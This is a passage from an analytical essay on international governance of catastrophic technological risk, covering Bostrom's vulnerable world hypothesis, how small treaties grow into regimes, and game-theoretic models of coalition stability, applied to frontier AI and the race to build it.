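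Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a forbidden act, and no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

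Partial measures would fail against nuclear weapons that were easy to make. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use them whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion people, that is at least 8,000 people. If police forces stopped 99% of them, the remaining 80 could still destroy a city each. An agreement on this technology would therefore need almost complete participation and compliance, whereas most international agreements can work despite some cheating and a few absent countries.

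Better policing would do little about a weapon that gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first, because the governments themselves are the danger. Even if global warming were much worse, emissions would take time to build up, so governments could punish polluters afterwards and let a few escape. The hypothesis is therefore a much stronger objection to muddling through in some fields than in others.

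Bostrom doubts that states will cooperate once they see the danger. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Governments also need time to explain why an agreement is necessary, negotiate it and build institutions, and there could be very little time between a clear warning and the point when protection must be in place.

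Bostrom thinks a general solution would need both extremely effective policing and global governance strong enough to compel states. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones that AI software would monitor. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person each year, less than 1% of world output.

Strong global control carries severe dangers, many of which Bostrom lists himself. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, nobody outside it could show that another system worked better. Whoever took power next could also use a surveillance network that governments had built only for emergencies. Strong global control could therefore be a final mistake too, and anyone who rejects small steps because some errors are irreversible has to apply the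 same test to it.

Others question whether the world is becoming vulnerable in this way. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) expressed scepticism about the trend and pointed to the drawbacks of relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether the remedy would be worth its dangers, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

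Bostrom's practical advice is much less drastic than his thought experiments. He suggests starting with the fields where such a discovery seems most likely, for instance by tracking laboratory equipment, checking the backgrounds of some biologists and letting only a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA. He warns that these small steps would protect against only some of the possible disasters, and perhaps only for a time.

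### Whether learning outruns the danger

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1% every year. The chance of getting through 50 years without one is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 39%. If the yearly chance instead starts at 1% and halves each year, the total chance never exceeds 2%, however many years pass, because it is at most 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on.

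| Yearly chance, starting at 1% | Chance of catastrophe within 50 years |
|---|---|
| Halves each year | 2% |
| Falls by a tenth each year | 9% |
| Stays the same | 39% |
| Rises by a twentieth each year | 88% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that a small risk today is a poor guide to the total. The total depends on whether people learn to reduce the risk faster than new technology raises it. If better rules halved the danger each year while more powerful technology doubled it, the yearly chance would stay at 1% and the 50-year total would again be 39%, even though regulators had improved every year.

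The table also depends on people having something to learn from. Reactor operators learned a lot from the Three Mile Island accident, which did little harm to public health. States have also made some of their stronger agreements after disasters, but they could do so only because they survived. When the first clear sign of error would be the catastrophe itself, the risk will fall only if people find the fault beforehand, through tests, near misses or theory.

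### How much time AI leaves for correction

A UN press release (2026) applies Collingridge's dilemma to AI, warning that governments may not get clear evidence until it is too late to use it. This could happen quickly. The UN's scientific panel on AI estimates that AI task capacity, the length of task a system can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double between about 9 and 15 times during a five-year negotiation.

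Over five years of talks, capacity would grow about 380-fold at the slower rate. If systems could do a day's work when the talks opened, they could do about a year and a half's work by the end. At the faster rate, capacity would grow almost 33,000-fold, to some 130 years of work. A figure that large is a good reason to doubt that the trend, or the measure, will hold for so long, and the danger of a task does not rise in proportion to its length. Even so, if negotiators spent five years agreeing on limits for today's models, those models would probably be obsolete by the time the talks ended. Annual revision would help, though capacity would still double one and a half to three times between meetings. States could do better by agreeing on a procedure that need not change with every generation, such as testing each new model before release.

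In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to speed up research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. New weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies and a race for resources in space could then force governments to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. If a century of change took ten years, a five-year negotiation would span fifty years of change. MacAskill and Moorhouse think some of these problems can't be left for later AI systems to solve, so they want preparation to begin now.

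Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect more time. They agree that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations, which change slowly, than on AI's capabilities. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They call for institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence, a view close to Wildavsky's.

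Who is right may depend on the harm. Before AI can displace most accountants or run a country's hospitals, thousands of organisations have to adopt it, and governments can watch and adjust as they do. But a developer could lose control of a model, or a criminal could use one to break into a power grid, without anyone else adopting it. Slow adoption may even make matters worse if defenders adopt AI slowly. Some dangerous uses fall in between. Someone who obtained the design of a new pathogen from an AI system would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill to make it. Bostrom's checks on DNA suppliers would apply at that stage, and governments can introduce them without first agreeing on how fast AI will advance.

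## How small international agreements are supposed to grow

Governments often defend a weak agreement as a first step towards a stronger one. *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes* points out that international regimes, the rules and institutions that govern a field, rarely appear fully formed, but something has to make them grow. In the United States that Lindblom described, officials who handled a problem badly would face it again in the next year's budget, whereas governments that sign a weak treaty can leave it weak. Scholars who applied incrementalism to relations between states therefore had to explain why a small agreement would grow, and they gave quite different answers.

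### A convention first, protocols later

Diplomats sometimes build an agreement in stages. Governments first sign a framework convention, which sets a broad aim and leaves most obligations vague, and then add specific obligations in separate treaties called protocols. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required very little of its members, and the Montreal Protocol followed two years later. The 1992 climate convention led to the Kyoto Protocol in the same way.

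The convention keeps governments meeting and gives them shared scientific advice, so they have a place to act if the evidence gets stronger or the costs fall. But it gives reluctant governments no new reason to accept a protocol. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas tried to fix this in their proposal for a framework convention on AI, reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). Their convention would list the protocols in advance, with timetables for negotiating them, and attract members with market access and a share of AI's benefits.

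### Experiments backed by a threat

Climate negotiators copied the two-stage form of the ozone treaties but achieved much less with it. According to a 2020 essay in Boston Review, they left out the mechanisms that made the Montreal Protocol work. Sabel and Victor (2016), in *Making the Paris Process More Effective*, call such mechanisms experimentalist governance.

The process starts when governments agree that a problem is urgent but do not know how to solve it. They set a provisional goal, as the Montreal Protocol's members did when they decided to halve the most widely used ozone-destroying chemicals by 1998, without knowing whether substitutes would be ready or whether half was the right amount. Firms and local regulators try out solutions and report the results. Experts from industry, universities and government compare the reports, and the members then tighten, relax or extend the goal.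 For example, when the chemicals had to be removed from asthma inhalers, an expert committee consulted doctors and manufacturers country by country, and warned the industry of a ban once several alternatives worked.

Sabel and Victor's account so far is close to Lindblom's, but they add a harsh sanction for participants who persistently refuse to cooperate or share information, which they call a penalty default. The usual example is exclusion from a valuable market. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a substitute costs a firm 10 to develop and that losing the market would cost it 100. The firm should invest if it thinks a ban is more than 10% likely. Each rival that finds a substitute makes a ban more likely, so a few early successes put pressure on the other firms to invest. Something like this happened after the chemical company DuPont disagreed with the rest of the industry and called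 for a phase-out.

Without the penalty, firms and governments can wait. Sabel and Victor feared that climate policy after the Paris Agreement could become "inaction that masquerades as real policy", and they wanted leading countries to experiment with trade measures against those that made no comparable effort. Sabel and Victor think a single negotiated bargain works better than experiments when governments already know what they want and what is achievable, as it did for American and Soviet nuclear weapons.

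A penalty also works only if someone can impose it. Industrialised countries could threaten trade sanctions against governments that undermined the Montreal Protocol, including Russia and later India and China. Robert Trager and colleagues have proposed something similar for AI. An international body would certify countries that meet its standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. The threat would probably work on countries that import their AI. It would work least well on the United States and China, which have large AI industries and home markets.

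### Many institutions instead of one

Keohane and Victor (2011), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, doubted that governments with such different interests would ever agree on one comprehensive climate treaty. Governments had instead built a regime complex, a loose set of separate arrangements, some of which can grow while others are stuck. Countries that cannot agree on emission limits may still cooperate on forests or technology, and a method that works in one arrangement can spread to others. Keohane and Victor did not consider looseness good in itself, and wanted to judge a regime complex by standards such as effectiveness, coherence and accountability.

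The political economist Elinor Ostrom put more weight on trust. *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (Ostrom, 2009) argues that, contrary to what the free-rider problem suggests, many groups cooperate voluntarily, especially when members can talk to one another and see who is keeping their word. In a study of 178 groups of forest users in 12 countries, regular monitoring by the group itself was associated with better forests, whether or not the group was formally organised or had strong social ties.

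Ostrom used the term "polycentric" for a system with many centres of decision-making. Such a system can grow because much of what helps the climate also has local benefits. Insulation cuts a family's heating bill, and cleaner traffic improves a city's air. People therefore act without waiting for a treaty, others copy what works, and seeing neighbours act makes people more willing to join in. Ostrom also doubted that large authorities know best. Cod fishers in Newfoundland predicted a collapse in the late 1980s, but the Canadian government trusted its own model, and the stock collapsed in 1992.

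Ostrom acknowledged that factories may move to countries with weaker rules and that some governments will let others do the work. The evidence from forests is also hard to extend to rival states, because a government can't enter a rival's weapons laboratory the way villagers can enter a forest and count the stumps. Some AI rules have local benefits. For example, a country that tests medical AI protects its own patients first. These benefits are smaller when a safeguard slows a country's own companies and the danger comes mostly from somebody else's model.

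If national governments are the obstacle, international organisations can try to bypass them. *Strengthening the transnational regime complex for climate change* recommends "orchestration", which means supporting and steering cities, companies and campaign groups directly, partly to put pressure on governments.

Stewart Patrick, an American scholar of international institutions, predicted less growth than any of these writers. In "The Unruled World" (2014), he argued that governments would not build a grand new system and should aim for "good enough" global governance, through whichever coalition suited each problem. The navies that fought piracy off Somalia are a good example, because they included rivals and needed no new treaty. They could also help without full participation, since every extra patrol ship made some sailors safer even if other countries sent none. This approach is much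 harder to apply to an AI agreement that fails unless all the leading developers join. In 2024 Patrick and Emma Klein nevertheless recommended a similar approach to AI, hoping that non-binding agreements would prepare the way for stronger ones.

### Failing forward

Erik Jones, Daniel Kelemen and Sophie Meunier proposed in "Failing Forward?" (2016), a study of the euro, that institutions grow through repeated crises. Governments with different preferences agree only on what the most reluctant will accept, so they create an incomplete institution. The missing parts eventually cause a crisis. The governments then add just enough to survive it, which leaves the institution incomplete and leads to another crisis.

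The euro began in 1999 without a common rescue fund or a common banking supervisor. After the debt crisis broke out in 2010, its members created both. The currency survived and its institutions grew stronger, but many people in the worst-affected countries suffered terribly. Jones and colleagues also warned that constant crises were eroding public support for European integration.

Failing forward depends on members finding it easier to repair the institution than to leave. That was true of the euro, since a country that left would have had to introduce a new currency in the middle of a banking panic. A country can leave a voluntary AI declaration with almost no difficulty, so a crisis might just as easily end the declaration as lead members to repair it.

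For a small agreement to grow, its members also have to survive the failures along the way. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* argues that other high-risk fields learned to coordinate over decades of practice, but that severe harms and short response times make this a bad way to learn about AI. It proposes a registry in which AI companies, governments and operators of critical infrastructure would file plans for specified emergencies. A public authority could then look for gaps and conflicts in the plans before an emergency. Because a company might file a plan for a costly response it doesn't intend to carry out, the proposal includes bonds that companies would forfeit if they failed to act.

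### Why a small agreement may stay small

In *Gridlock* (2013), Thomas Hale, David Held and Kevin Young argued that past success makes further cooperation harder. The institutions founded after 1945 helped countries trade and grow. That trade and growth tied their economies together, which created more complicated problems, and gave more countries the power to refuse agreements. Meanwhile the old institutions kept their rules, and governments added new institutions that overlapped with them.

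The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today. Suppose each member has a 1% chance of blocking any given proposal, independently of the others. If proposals required unanimity, about 60% would pass with 51 members, but only 14% with 193. Real governments vote in blocs and put pressure on one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why adding obligations to an agreement may become harder as it gains members.

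Institutions can also drift, meaning that their rules stay the same while the world changes. The health regulations had drifted by the time SARS appeared. Taking on more work does not necessarily prevent drift. *When Knowledge Is Power* (Haas, 1991) distinguishes organisations that only add new tasks from those that re-examine their purpose, which Haas called learning. The World Bank moved from rebuilding Europe to promoting industry and then to reducing poverty, and Haas thought it eventually learned. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, argued over its basic mission for decades while its authority declined, a pattern Haas called "turbulent nongrowth".

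When several institutions cover the same subject, governments and companies can choose whichever one suits them, a practice called forum shopping. UN talks on cybersecurity show how this can stop an agreement from growing. An expert group failed to agree in 2017, after which the United States wanted to continue with a small group and Russia wanted a forum open to every member. The UN ended up with both, and progress slowed. Stanford FSI's *Big Frameworks Won’t Fix AI’s Global Governance Gaps*, by a former South Korean delegate to the talks, contrasts them with a narrow UN rule on the cybersecurity of vehicles. Negotiators began work on that rule in 2018 and approved it in 2020. Japan and South Korea soon adopted it, and its scope later expanded to motorcycles. This is evidence that a small agreement can grow quickly, but the case was an easy one because carmakers gain from one standard for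 many markets.

A shallow agreement may even crowd out a deeper one. Leaders can claim to have dealt with the problem, and people who profit from the arrangement have a strong reason to oppose reform. The Kyoto Protocol let companies in developing countries earn credits by cutting emissions, including those of HFC-23, a greenhouse gas from refrigerant factories. According to figures that Ostrom cites, buyers paid more than €4.7 billion for HFC-23 credits, when destroying the gas would have cost about €100 million. Some manufacturers produced more of the gas so they could be paid to destroy it.

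This does not prove that Kyoto displaced a better treaty, because nobody can observe the treaty that governments would otherwise have signed. Starting shallow has also worked in human rights law, which began with broad but undemanding commitments that deepened over the following decades.

### Lindblom's conditions applied to states

Small steps worked in Lindblom's America partly because of conditions that states often lack.

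1. The main states must find the present arrangement tolerable. Most governments can live with the space treaties, but an island country losing land to the sea may find the climate agreements intolerable. Frontier AI hardly has an arrangement to adjust.
2. The rules must change faster than the problem. Montreal's members can tighten the deadline for a listed chemical at a meeting, without ratifying a new treaty. The Council of Europe adopted a binding convention on AI in 2024, but its conventions have usually been slow to win ratification, and AI changes within months.
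3. Results must appear soon, with causes that governments can trace. Scientists can measure ozone-destroying gases in the air. For AI, the British government's testing institute said in 2024 that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe.
4. A small step must do some good by itself. One country's emission cuts slow global warming slightly. One company's decision to withhold a dangerous model achieves little if a competitor releases an equally capable one.
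5. States must be able to survive and reverse their mistakes. They can repeal a reporting rule, but they cannot recall copied model weights.
6. Every serious interest needs a watchdog. Future generations have no seat at any negotiation, and many living people have little influence. The UN estimated in 2024 that a hundred countries had joined none of the seven main international AI initiatives. Watchdogs may also give up, as the digital rights group Access Now did when it left the industry-backed Partnership on AI in 2020.
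7. One state's gain must not regularly cost others more. Shared technical standards usually pass this test. American controls on chip exports are meant to hold back China's AI, and a Chinese delegate told the UN Security Council in 2023 that they damaged the prospects for cooperation.
8. The same parties must keep returning. States do meet repeatedly, but a government that dislikes the results can leave, whereas an American agency cannot leave the United States.
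9. Common rules must keep the parties' adjustments peaceful. The political scientist Vincent Ostrom defined a polycentric order as one in which separate parts adjust to one another "within a general system of rules". American cities have courts above them to enforce such rules. States have no comparable authority, and military rivalry is where they most need one.

Treaty design can make up for some of these weaknesses. A penalty can discourage states from leaving, and a treaty that takes effect only when enough states have joined removes the fear of acting alone. Design helps much less when the harm is irreversible or the technology has changed by the next meeting.

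### One AI institution or many

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp asked in "Fragmentation and the Future" (2020) whether AI needs a central international body. Such a body could have more political power, avoid duplicated work and prevent forum shopping, but it could also be slow and brittle, and strict rules might keep important countries out. They concluded that a central body could be better than fragmentation if it were designed well, but worse if it were designed badly, because governments would be stuck with it. They expected fragmentation to continue for the time being, so they advised watching whether the separate institutions organised themselves or were inadequate.

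Roberts and colleagues want to strengthen the existing regime complex and would have an expert body set common goals. They suggest that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, could fill this role for now, ideally with a G20 mandate. Better information would create peer pressure, which could lead to firmer agreements. They reject a powerful central agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, partly because AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear materials.

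That argument is good for most AI but weaker for frontier models. Proposals for AI treaties often rely on limits to training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, because the necessary chips come from a concentrated supply chain. The atomic agency's history also gives some support to those who want a central body, since it shows that a central institution can start small too. Governments founded the agency in 1957, but it gained substantial powers only after they concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

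Peer pressure has worked poorly so far. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but Roberts and colleagues reported in 2024 that fewer than a quarter had worked with the agency to implement it.

Turbov (2026) is more hopeful in *Beyond the AI arms race*, a study of 1,041 policy documents from bodies as different as NATO and the African Union. Without central coordination, these bodies' priorities were converging on matters such as accountability, data protection and help for workers. This looks like Lindblom's mutual adjustment, but documents are better evidence of what institutions want to be seen supporting than of what governments do. For instance, every G20 member endorses fairness in AI, yet the European Union restricts facial recognition while China allows systems that identify people's ethnicity.

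Maas returned to the subject in *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), which offers ways to judge whether a set of institutions is effective, resilient and coherent, but deliberately does not recommend a single design. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, objects that Maas keeps discussing what "we" should do without explaining why the people who hold power would do it. Governments control markets and the supply of chips, but a few companies decide what to build, how quickly, and when to release it. In the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments committed to making their laws on digital technology comply with international law, but only called on companies to respect human rights.

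State power over AI can also change with an election. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced controls on the weights of some advanced models, but the next administration declined to enforce them. Chesterman expects major institutional change only after a crisis.

Several of the older theories also fail to explain why a powerful company or government would accept a limit it dislikes. A framework convention provides a meeting place, and a regime complex provides several. Sabel and Victor's theory is the most convincing of the group because it explains this acceptance with the penalty default, but it requires somebody powerful to want the agreement to succeed.

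### Whether frontier AI escapes regime complexes

Max (2025) argues in *High vs. Low AGI* that the most strategically important AI will not have a regime complex. Max divides artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across many kinds of task, into commercial systems and systems that states build for military and intelligence purposes. Commercial AI has overlapping institutions that deal with shared problems. Rival military programmes have no such shared problem, because each exists to defeat the other. Max therefore expects cooperation on commercial standards to continue indefinitely alongside an unmanaged military race, but to have little effect on that race.

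If Max is right, Roberts and colleagues could succeed completely in their own field without reducing the greatest danger. But the two kinds of AI are hard to keep apart. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic argued publicly over military use of Claude, a commercial model. Later events have also weakened Max's main comparison, which relies on a 2020 study of how energy trade between Russia and the European Union survived their political crisis. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU drastically reduced its purchases of Russian gas, which shows that conflict over security can spread into commercial cooperation.

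Rivals have also limited military competition without trusting each other. In 1958 the Soviet Union and then the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing a treaty. The pause ended in 1961, but two years later they agreed to a permanent ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each could detect the other's larger atmospheric tests from abroad, but a secret AI project would be harder to detect.

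## Game theory on which agreements hold as stakes and numbers rise

A small agreement can grow only if states choose to join and stay. Game theorists study those choices by giving each state a payoff for every outcome, then looking for a group that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. In the simplest model that group is very small, and it includes the smallest share of states when cooperation would be most valuable. This result depends heavily on a few assumptions, especially about what happens after a state leaves.

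### Why only three states join

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) examines how many states would join a self-enforcing agreement. The simplest version of the argument has N identical states. Each can act at a cost of c, for instance by closing its coal plants, and every state gains b from each state that acts. No state acts alone, because b is less than c, but all would be better off if all acted, because c is less than N times b.

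States first decide whether to join an agreement. The members then do whatever is best for them as a group, and each outsider does what is best for itself. Acting costs a state c and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of b. If k members act, each gets kb − c, so they act only if kb is at least c.

In an example with 200 states, each state that acts loses c = 10 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of b = 4. Two members of an agreement would not act, because each would gain 8 and lose 10. Three members would act, and each would get 12 − 10 = 2. If one left, the other two would stop acting and the leaver would get nothing, so all three stay. With four members, each gets 16 − 10 = 6, but a member that leaves gets 12 without acting, because the other three still gain by acting. A group of four therefore loses a member, and so does any larger group.

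A state stays in an agreement only if its departure would make the other members stop contributing. The stable membership is therefore the smallest whole number at or above c/b, where c is what contributing costs a state and b is the benefit each state gets from one member's contribution.

| | b = 4 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| **c/b** | 2.5 | 33.3 |
| **Stable membership** | 3 | 34 |
| **World's gain if all 200 act** | 158,000 | 10,000 |
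| **World's gain from the stable agreement** | 2,370 | 1,700 |
| **Share of the possible gain** | 1.5% | 17% |

Agreements have the fewest members when the stakes are highest, because a valuable action is worth continuing even in a small group. If each state gains 4 from every act, three states will carry on after others leave, so a larger group cannot credibly threaten to stop. If each state gains only 0.3, a group of 34 falls apart when one member leaves, which keeps all 34 in. The three states still do slightly more good in total than the 34, so an agreement with few members does not always achieve little.

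The number of states in the world does not affect c/b. An agreement with three members includes 30% of the states in a world of ten, but 1.5% in a world of 200. Barrett concluded that self-enforcing agreements can do little when many countries share a resource.

The simple version ignores that governments can also choose how much to do. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) models this choice with a cost that rises with the square of effort. In convenient units, each member of a group of m makes m − 1 units of effort beyond what it would do alone. In a group of three, each member makes 2 units at a cost of 2 and receives 4 from its partners, for a net gain of 2. A state that left would also get 2, because the remaining two would make 1 unit each, so each member is just willing to stay. In a group of four, each member nets 4.5 but would get 6 by leaving. The limit is again three members,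 and in this model higher stakes make those three do more without attracting a fourth.

The economist William Nordhaus calls this general finding the "small coalition paradox". *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) also estimates what countries would do without an agreement. A country that counts only its own climate damage would set a carbon price equal to the efficient price multiplied by its share of world damage. If damage is proportional to the size of each economy, the average price would be about 12% of the efficient price. With two equal countries, each would set half the efficient price, and with ten, each would set a tenth. Having few players should therefore help with AI if most of the harm from an accident would fall on the countries building it.

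### What a state expects after it leaves

In these models, a state that leaves assumes that the remaining members will adjust their efforts and stay together. If states look further ahead, larger groups can also be stable. In Harstad's example, a group of four shrinks to three. A member of a group of five can foresee that if it left, the remaining four would also shrink to three. Losing two partners is worse than losing one, so all five stay. By the same reasoning, groups of 8, 13 and 20 are also stable.

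Another school of theorists assumes that the whole treaty collapses if any country leaves, which makes joining worthwhile for every country. In *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) place foresight between this pessimistic assumption and the optimistic one in the basic model. Total collapse seems the least realistic of the three assumptions, since the other Kyoto members carried on after Canada withdrew in 2011. Grabisch and colleagues also find that charging countries for leaving can make the stable group larger.

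The basic model allows only one coalition, which Harstad considers unrealistic. If several can form, the 200 states in the first example, where b = 4, could form 66 groups of three, and 198 states would act. A state that left its group would save 10, but its two partners would also stop acting, and it would lose the 12 it had gained from the three actions. The 66 groups would capture 99% of the possible gain. This result is fragile, because each state is only 2 units better off by staying, out of a payoff of 782, and it depends on states acting either fully or not at all. When countries can vary their effort, small groups achieve much less. Nordhaus finds that ten identical countries would form five pairs and reach only a fifth of the efficient carbon price. A regime complex may therefore do better than one small treaty but still fall far short of solving the problem.

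Real states also differ in size and interests. According to Grabisch and colleagues, earlier work on unequal countries found that large coalitions hold only if they include countries that gain a lot from emitting and suffer little from pollution. Such members add little to the cuts. Richer members could pay reluctant ones, but Nordhaus warns that bargaining over payments may be unstable. Suppose three countries share a gain of 300 equally, and any two can form a majority. Two can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, but the third can then offer one of them more.

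### Repeated rounds and the end of the race

Barrett's second model adds repeated rounds, which sustained cooperation between the two neighbours in the Great Lakes example. With three states, and again b = 4 and c = 10, each state gets 2 per round while all three act. A state that cheats gets 8 in that round, because it benefits from the other two states' actions without acting itself. If the other two then stop acting for good, it gets nothing afterwards.

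The discount factor, d, is the weight a state gives to the next round compared with the present one. Permanent cooperation is worth 2 + 2d + 2d² + …, which sums to 2/(1 − d). That is at least 8 if d is at least 0.75. A state with a discount factor of 0.95 values cooperation at 40 and has no reason to cheat.

If each round carries a 30% chance that somebody wins the race and the agreement becomes worthless, the next round counts for only 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 as much as the current one. Cooperation is then worth about 6, less than the 8 from cheating, so the agreement fails even though the states are just as patient. It would survive a chance of up to about 21% per round. Climate talks have no race that one side can win, which is a reason to expect repetition to help more there than in a race for advanced AI.

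Slow detection also weakens the agreement. If the others take two rounds to notice cheating, the cheater collects a payoff of 8 twice, and the discount factor must be at least about 0.87, instead of 0.75, for cooperation to hold.

With 200 states, a threat by everyone to stop cooperating forever would deter even very impatient states if they believed it, because full cooperation gives each state 790 per round and cheating gives 796 only once. But they would not believe it. To punish one absentee, the other 199 would each have to give up 786 per round, and they would soon agree to start cooperating again. In the group of three the threat is believable, because the remaining two would each lose 2 per round by continuing to cooperate without the third. Barrett therefore allowed only punishments that states would not later negotiate away, and this model gave equally discouraging results for large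 groups.

### Clubs, thresholds and long contracts

States can avoid relying on threats that are not credible by using a penalty unrelated to the original problem. In the example with b = 4, a state that joins a large agreement pays 10 and gains 4 from its own action, a net loss of 6. If outsiders faced a penalty of more than 6, all 200 states would join. The penalty needed does not rise with the number of states.

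Members of Nordhaus's Climate Club would keep their carbon price above an agreed minimum, such as $25 per ton, and penalize non-members with a uniform tariff on all imports from them. In his model of 15 regions, a 2% tariff would cost the United States about $10 billion a year if it alone stayed out. Fairly low tariffs would attract high participation for carbon prices of up to about $50 per ton. Large importers can also gain from a tariff, so members would not hurt themselves by imposing it.

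This penalty may be too weak while the club is small. If each member's tariff costs an outsider 0.05, the penalty reaches 6 only when the club has 120 members, so a club of three would not grow. Nordhaus's large economies can start a club more easily because they would profit from the tariff even as the only member. But he would change trade law to forbid retaliation, and without that change outsiders could respond with their own tariffs. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, thought that powerful trade restrictions might lack credibility and legitimacy.

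*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes a club of democracies that would admit only AI services meeting verifiable safety standards, much like the certification scheme from Trager and colleagues. Losing market access would do little to restrain a government that expected a decisive military advantage, because the penalty does not increase with the expected gain.

A treaty can also be written to take effect only once a certain number of states have ratified it. If b = 4 and the threshold is 200, each state's decision determines whether it gets 790 or nothing, so all 200 ratify. With a threshold of 150, members get 590 each and the 50 outsiders get 600. States would argue over who could stay out, but everyone would be far better off than with three members. But the threshold has to be credible. If 199 states had ratified and the last refused, the 199 would each lose 786 by insisting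 on the clause. A threshold is most credible when the members would not want to go ahead without the missing state.

The length of the contract may also create pressure. Climate treaties usually limit emissions and leave each country to decide how much to invest in clean technology. A country that has built wind farms can cut emissions cheaply, so its partners will ask it for larger cuts in the next negotiation. Countries expect this and invest too little before talks, which economists call the hold-up problem.

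Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, found that this problem can support a large coalition. When all the expected members join, they sign a long treaty, which postpones the next negotiation. If one stays away, the others may sign a short treaty, hoping it will soon return. They then invest less and pollute more, which hurts the absent country too and makes staying away less attractive.

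The size of the effect varies widely. By Harstad's formulas, with a discount factor of 0.95, up to 41 countries can cooperate if the marginal cost of clean technology rises as fast as the marginal cost of doing without energy. If it rises twice as fast, the limit falls to four. Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) found that the large coalition also disappears if some clean technology is cheap and quick to install, because the hold-up problem then hardly matters.

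A long contract is hard to combine with frequent revision. Harstad finds that the best contract length is shorter when the future is more uncertain, which suggests short terms for AI. He also describes how countries can get some of the benefits of both by keeping the old limits in force as the default while they negotiate new ones. A country that has invested can then accept the default if the talks fail, so it bargains from a stronger position.

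### Broad agreements that ask for little

Under pledge and review, a country probably gives less weight to other members' gains than it would in a jointly negotiated treaty. Harstad represents this weight with a number w, which is 1 if members value one another's gains as much as their own and close to 0 if they nearly ignore them. In the model with variable effort, up to 1 + 2/w countries will stay in the agreement. The table applies this formula to a world of 200 states.

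| Weight on others' gains | Largest stable membership | Effort per member | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 21 | 2 | 42 |
| 0.01 | 200 | About 2 | About 400 |

Each member makes about the same effort in all three cases, because it gives less weight to each partner's gains but has more partners, so the broad agreement achieves far more than the narrow one. This is probably the best formal argument for muddling through, since it explains why governments would prefer modest pledges to a strict treaty that few would join. But if all 200 states gave one another's gains full weight, each would make 199 units of effort. The broad agreement therefore produces 1% of the ideal effort and about 2% of the possible gain.

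Harstad adds that the broad design is better only if it attracts many more countries and few of them would have accepted a demanding treaty anyway. The model also assumes that every unit of effort does equal good. If effort achieves nothing until it reaches some threshold, as with the flood wall, 200 modest pledges may achieve no more than three.

### When one holdout spoils the result

No country can free-ride in a weakest-link problem, but cooperation still gets harder as more countries are involved, because each has to trust more of the others. In the earlier two-country example, each country had to be 75% confident in the other. With the same payoffs and ten countries deciding independently, each would have to be about 97% confident in every other country, and with 200, almost 99.9%.

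Some writers think that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, also depends mainly on confidence. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call it a trust dilemma because racing increases the danger of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI, so they argue that a state that puts survival first would rather hold back if its rival did too. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, also criticises the common assumption that racing is better whatever the other side does. The dispute is partly about what governments believe. If one government fears losing control and the other thinks it can manage the risk, the first faces a trust dilemma while the second prefers to race whatever its rival does.

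A third or fourth developer would make confidence harder to establish. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* addresses this by relying on the United States and China to bring other developers into the agreement or suppress their work. That would reduce the problem to two main players but make the agreement less voluntary for everyone else.

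### Racing to build AI first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens if nobody agrees to stop. Several teams compete to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI is safe with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

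A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

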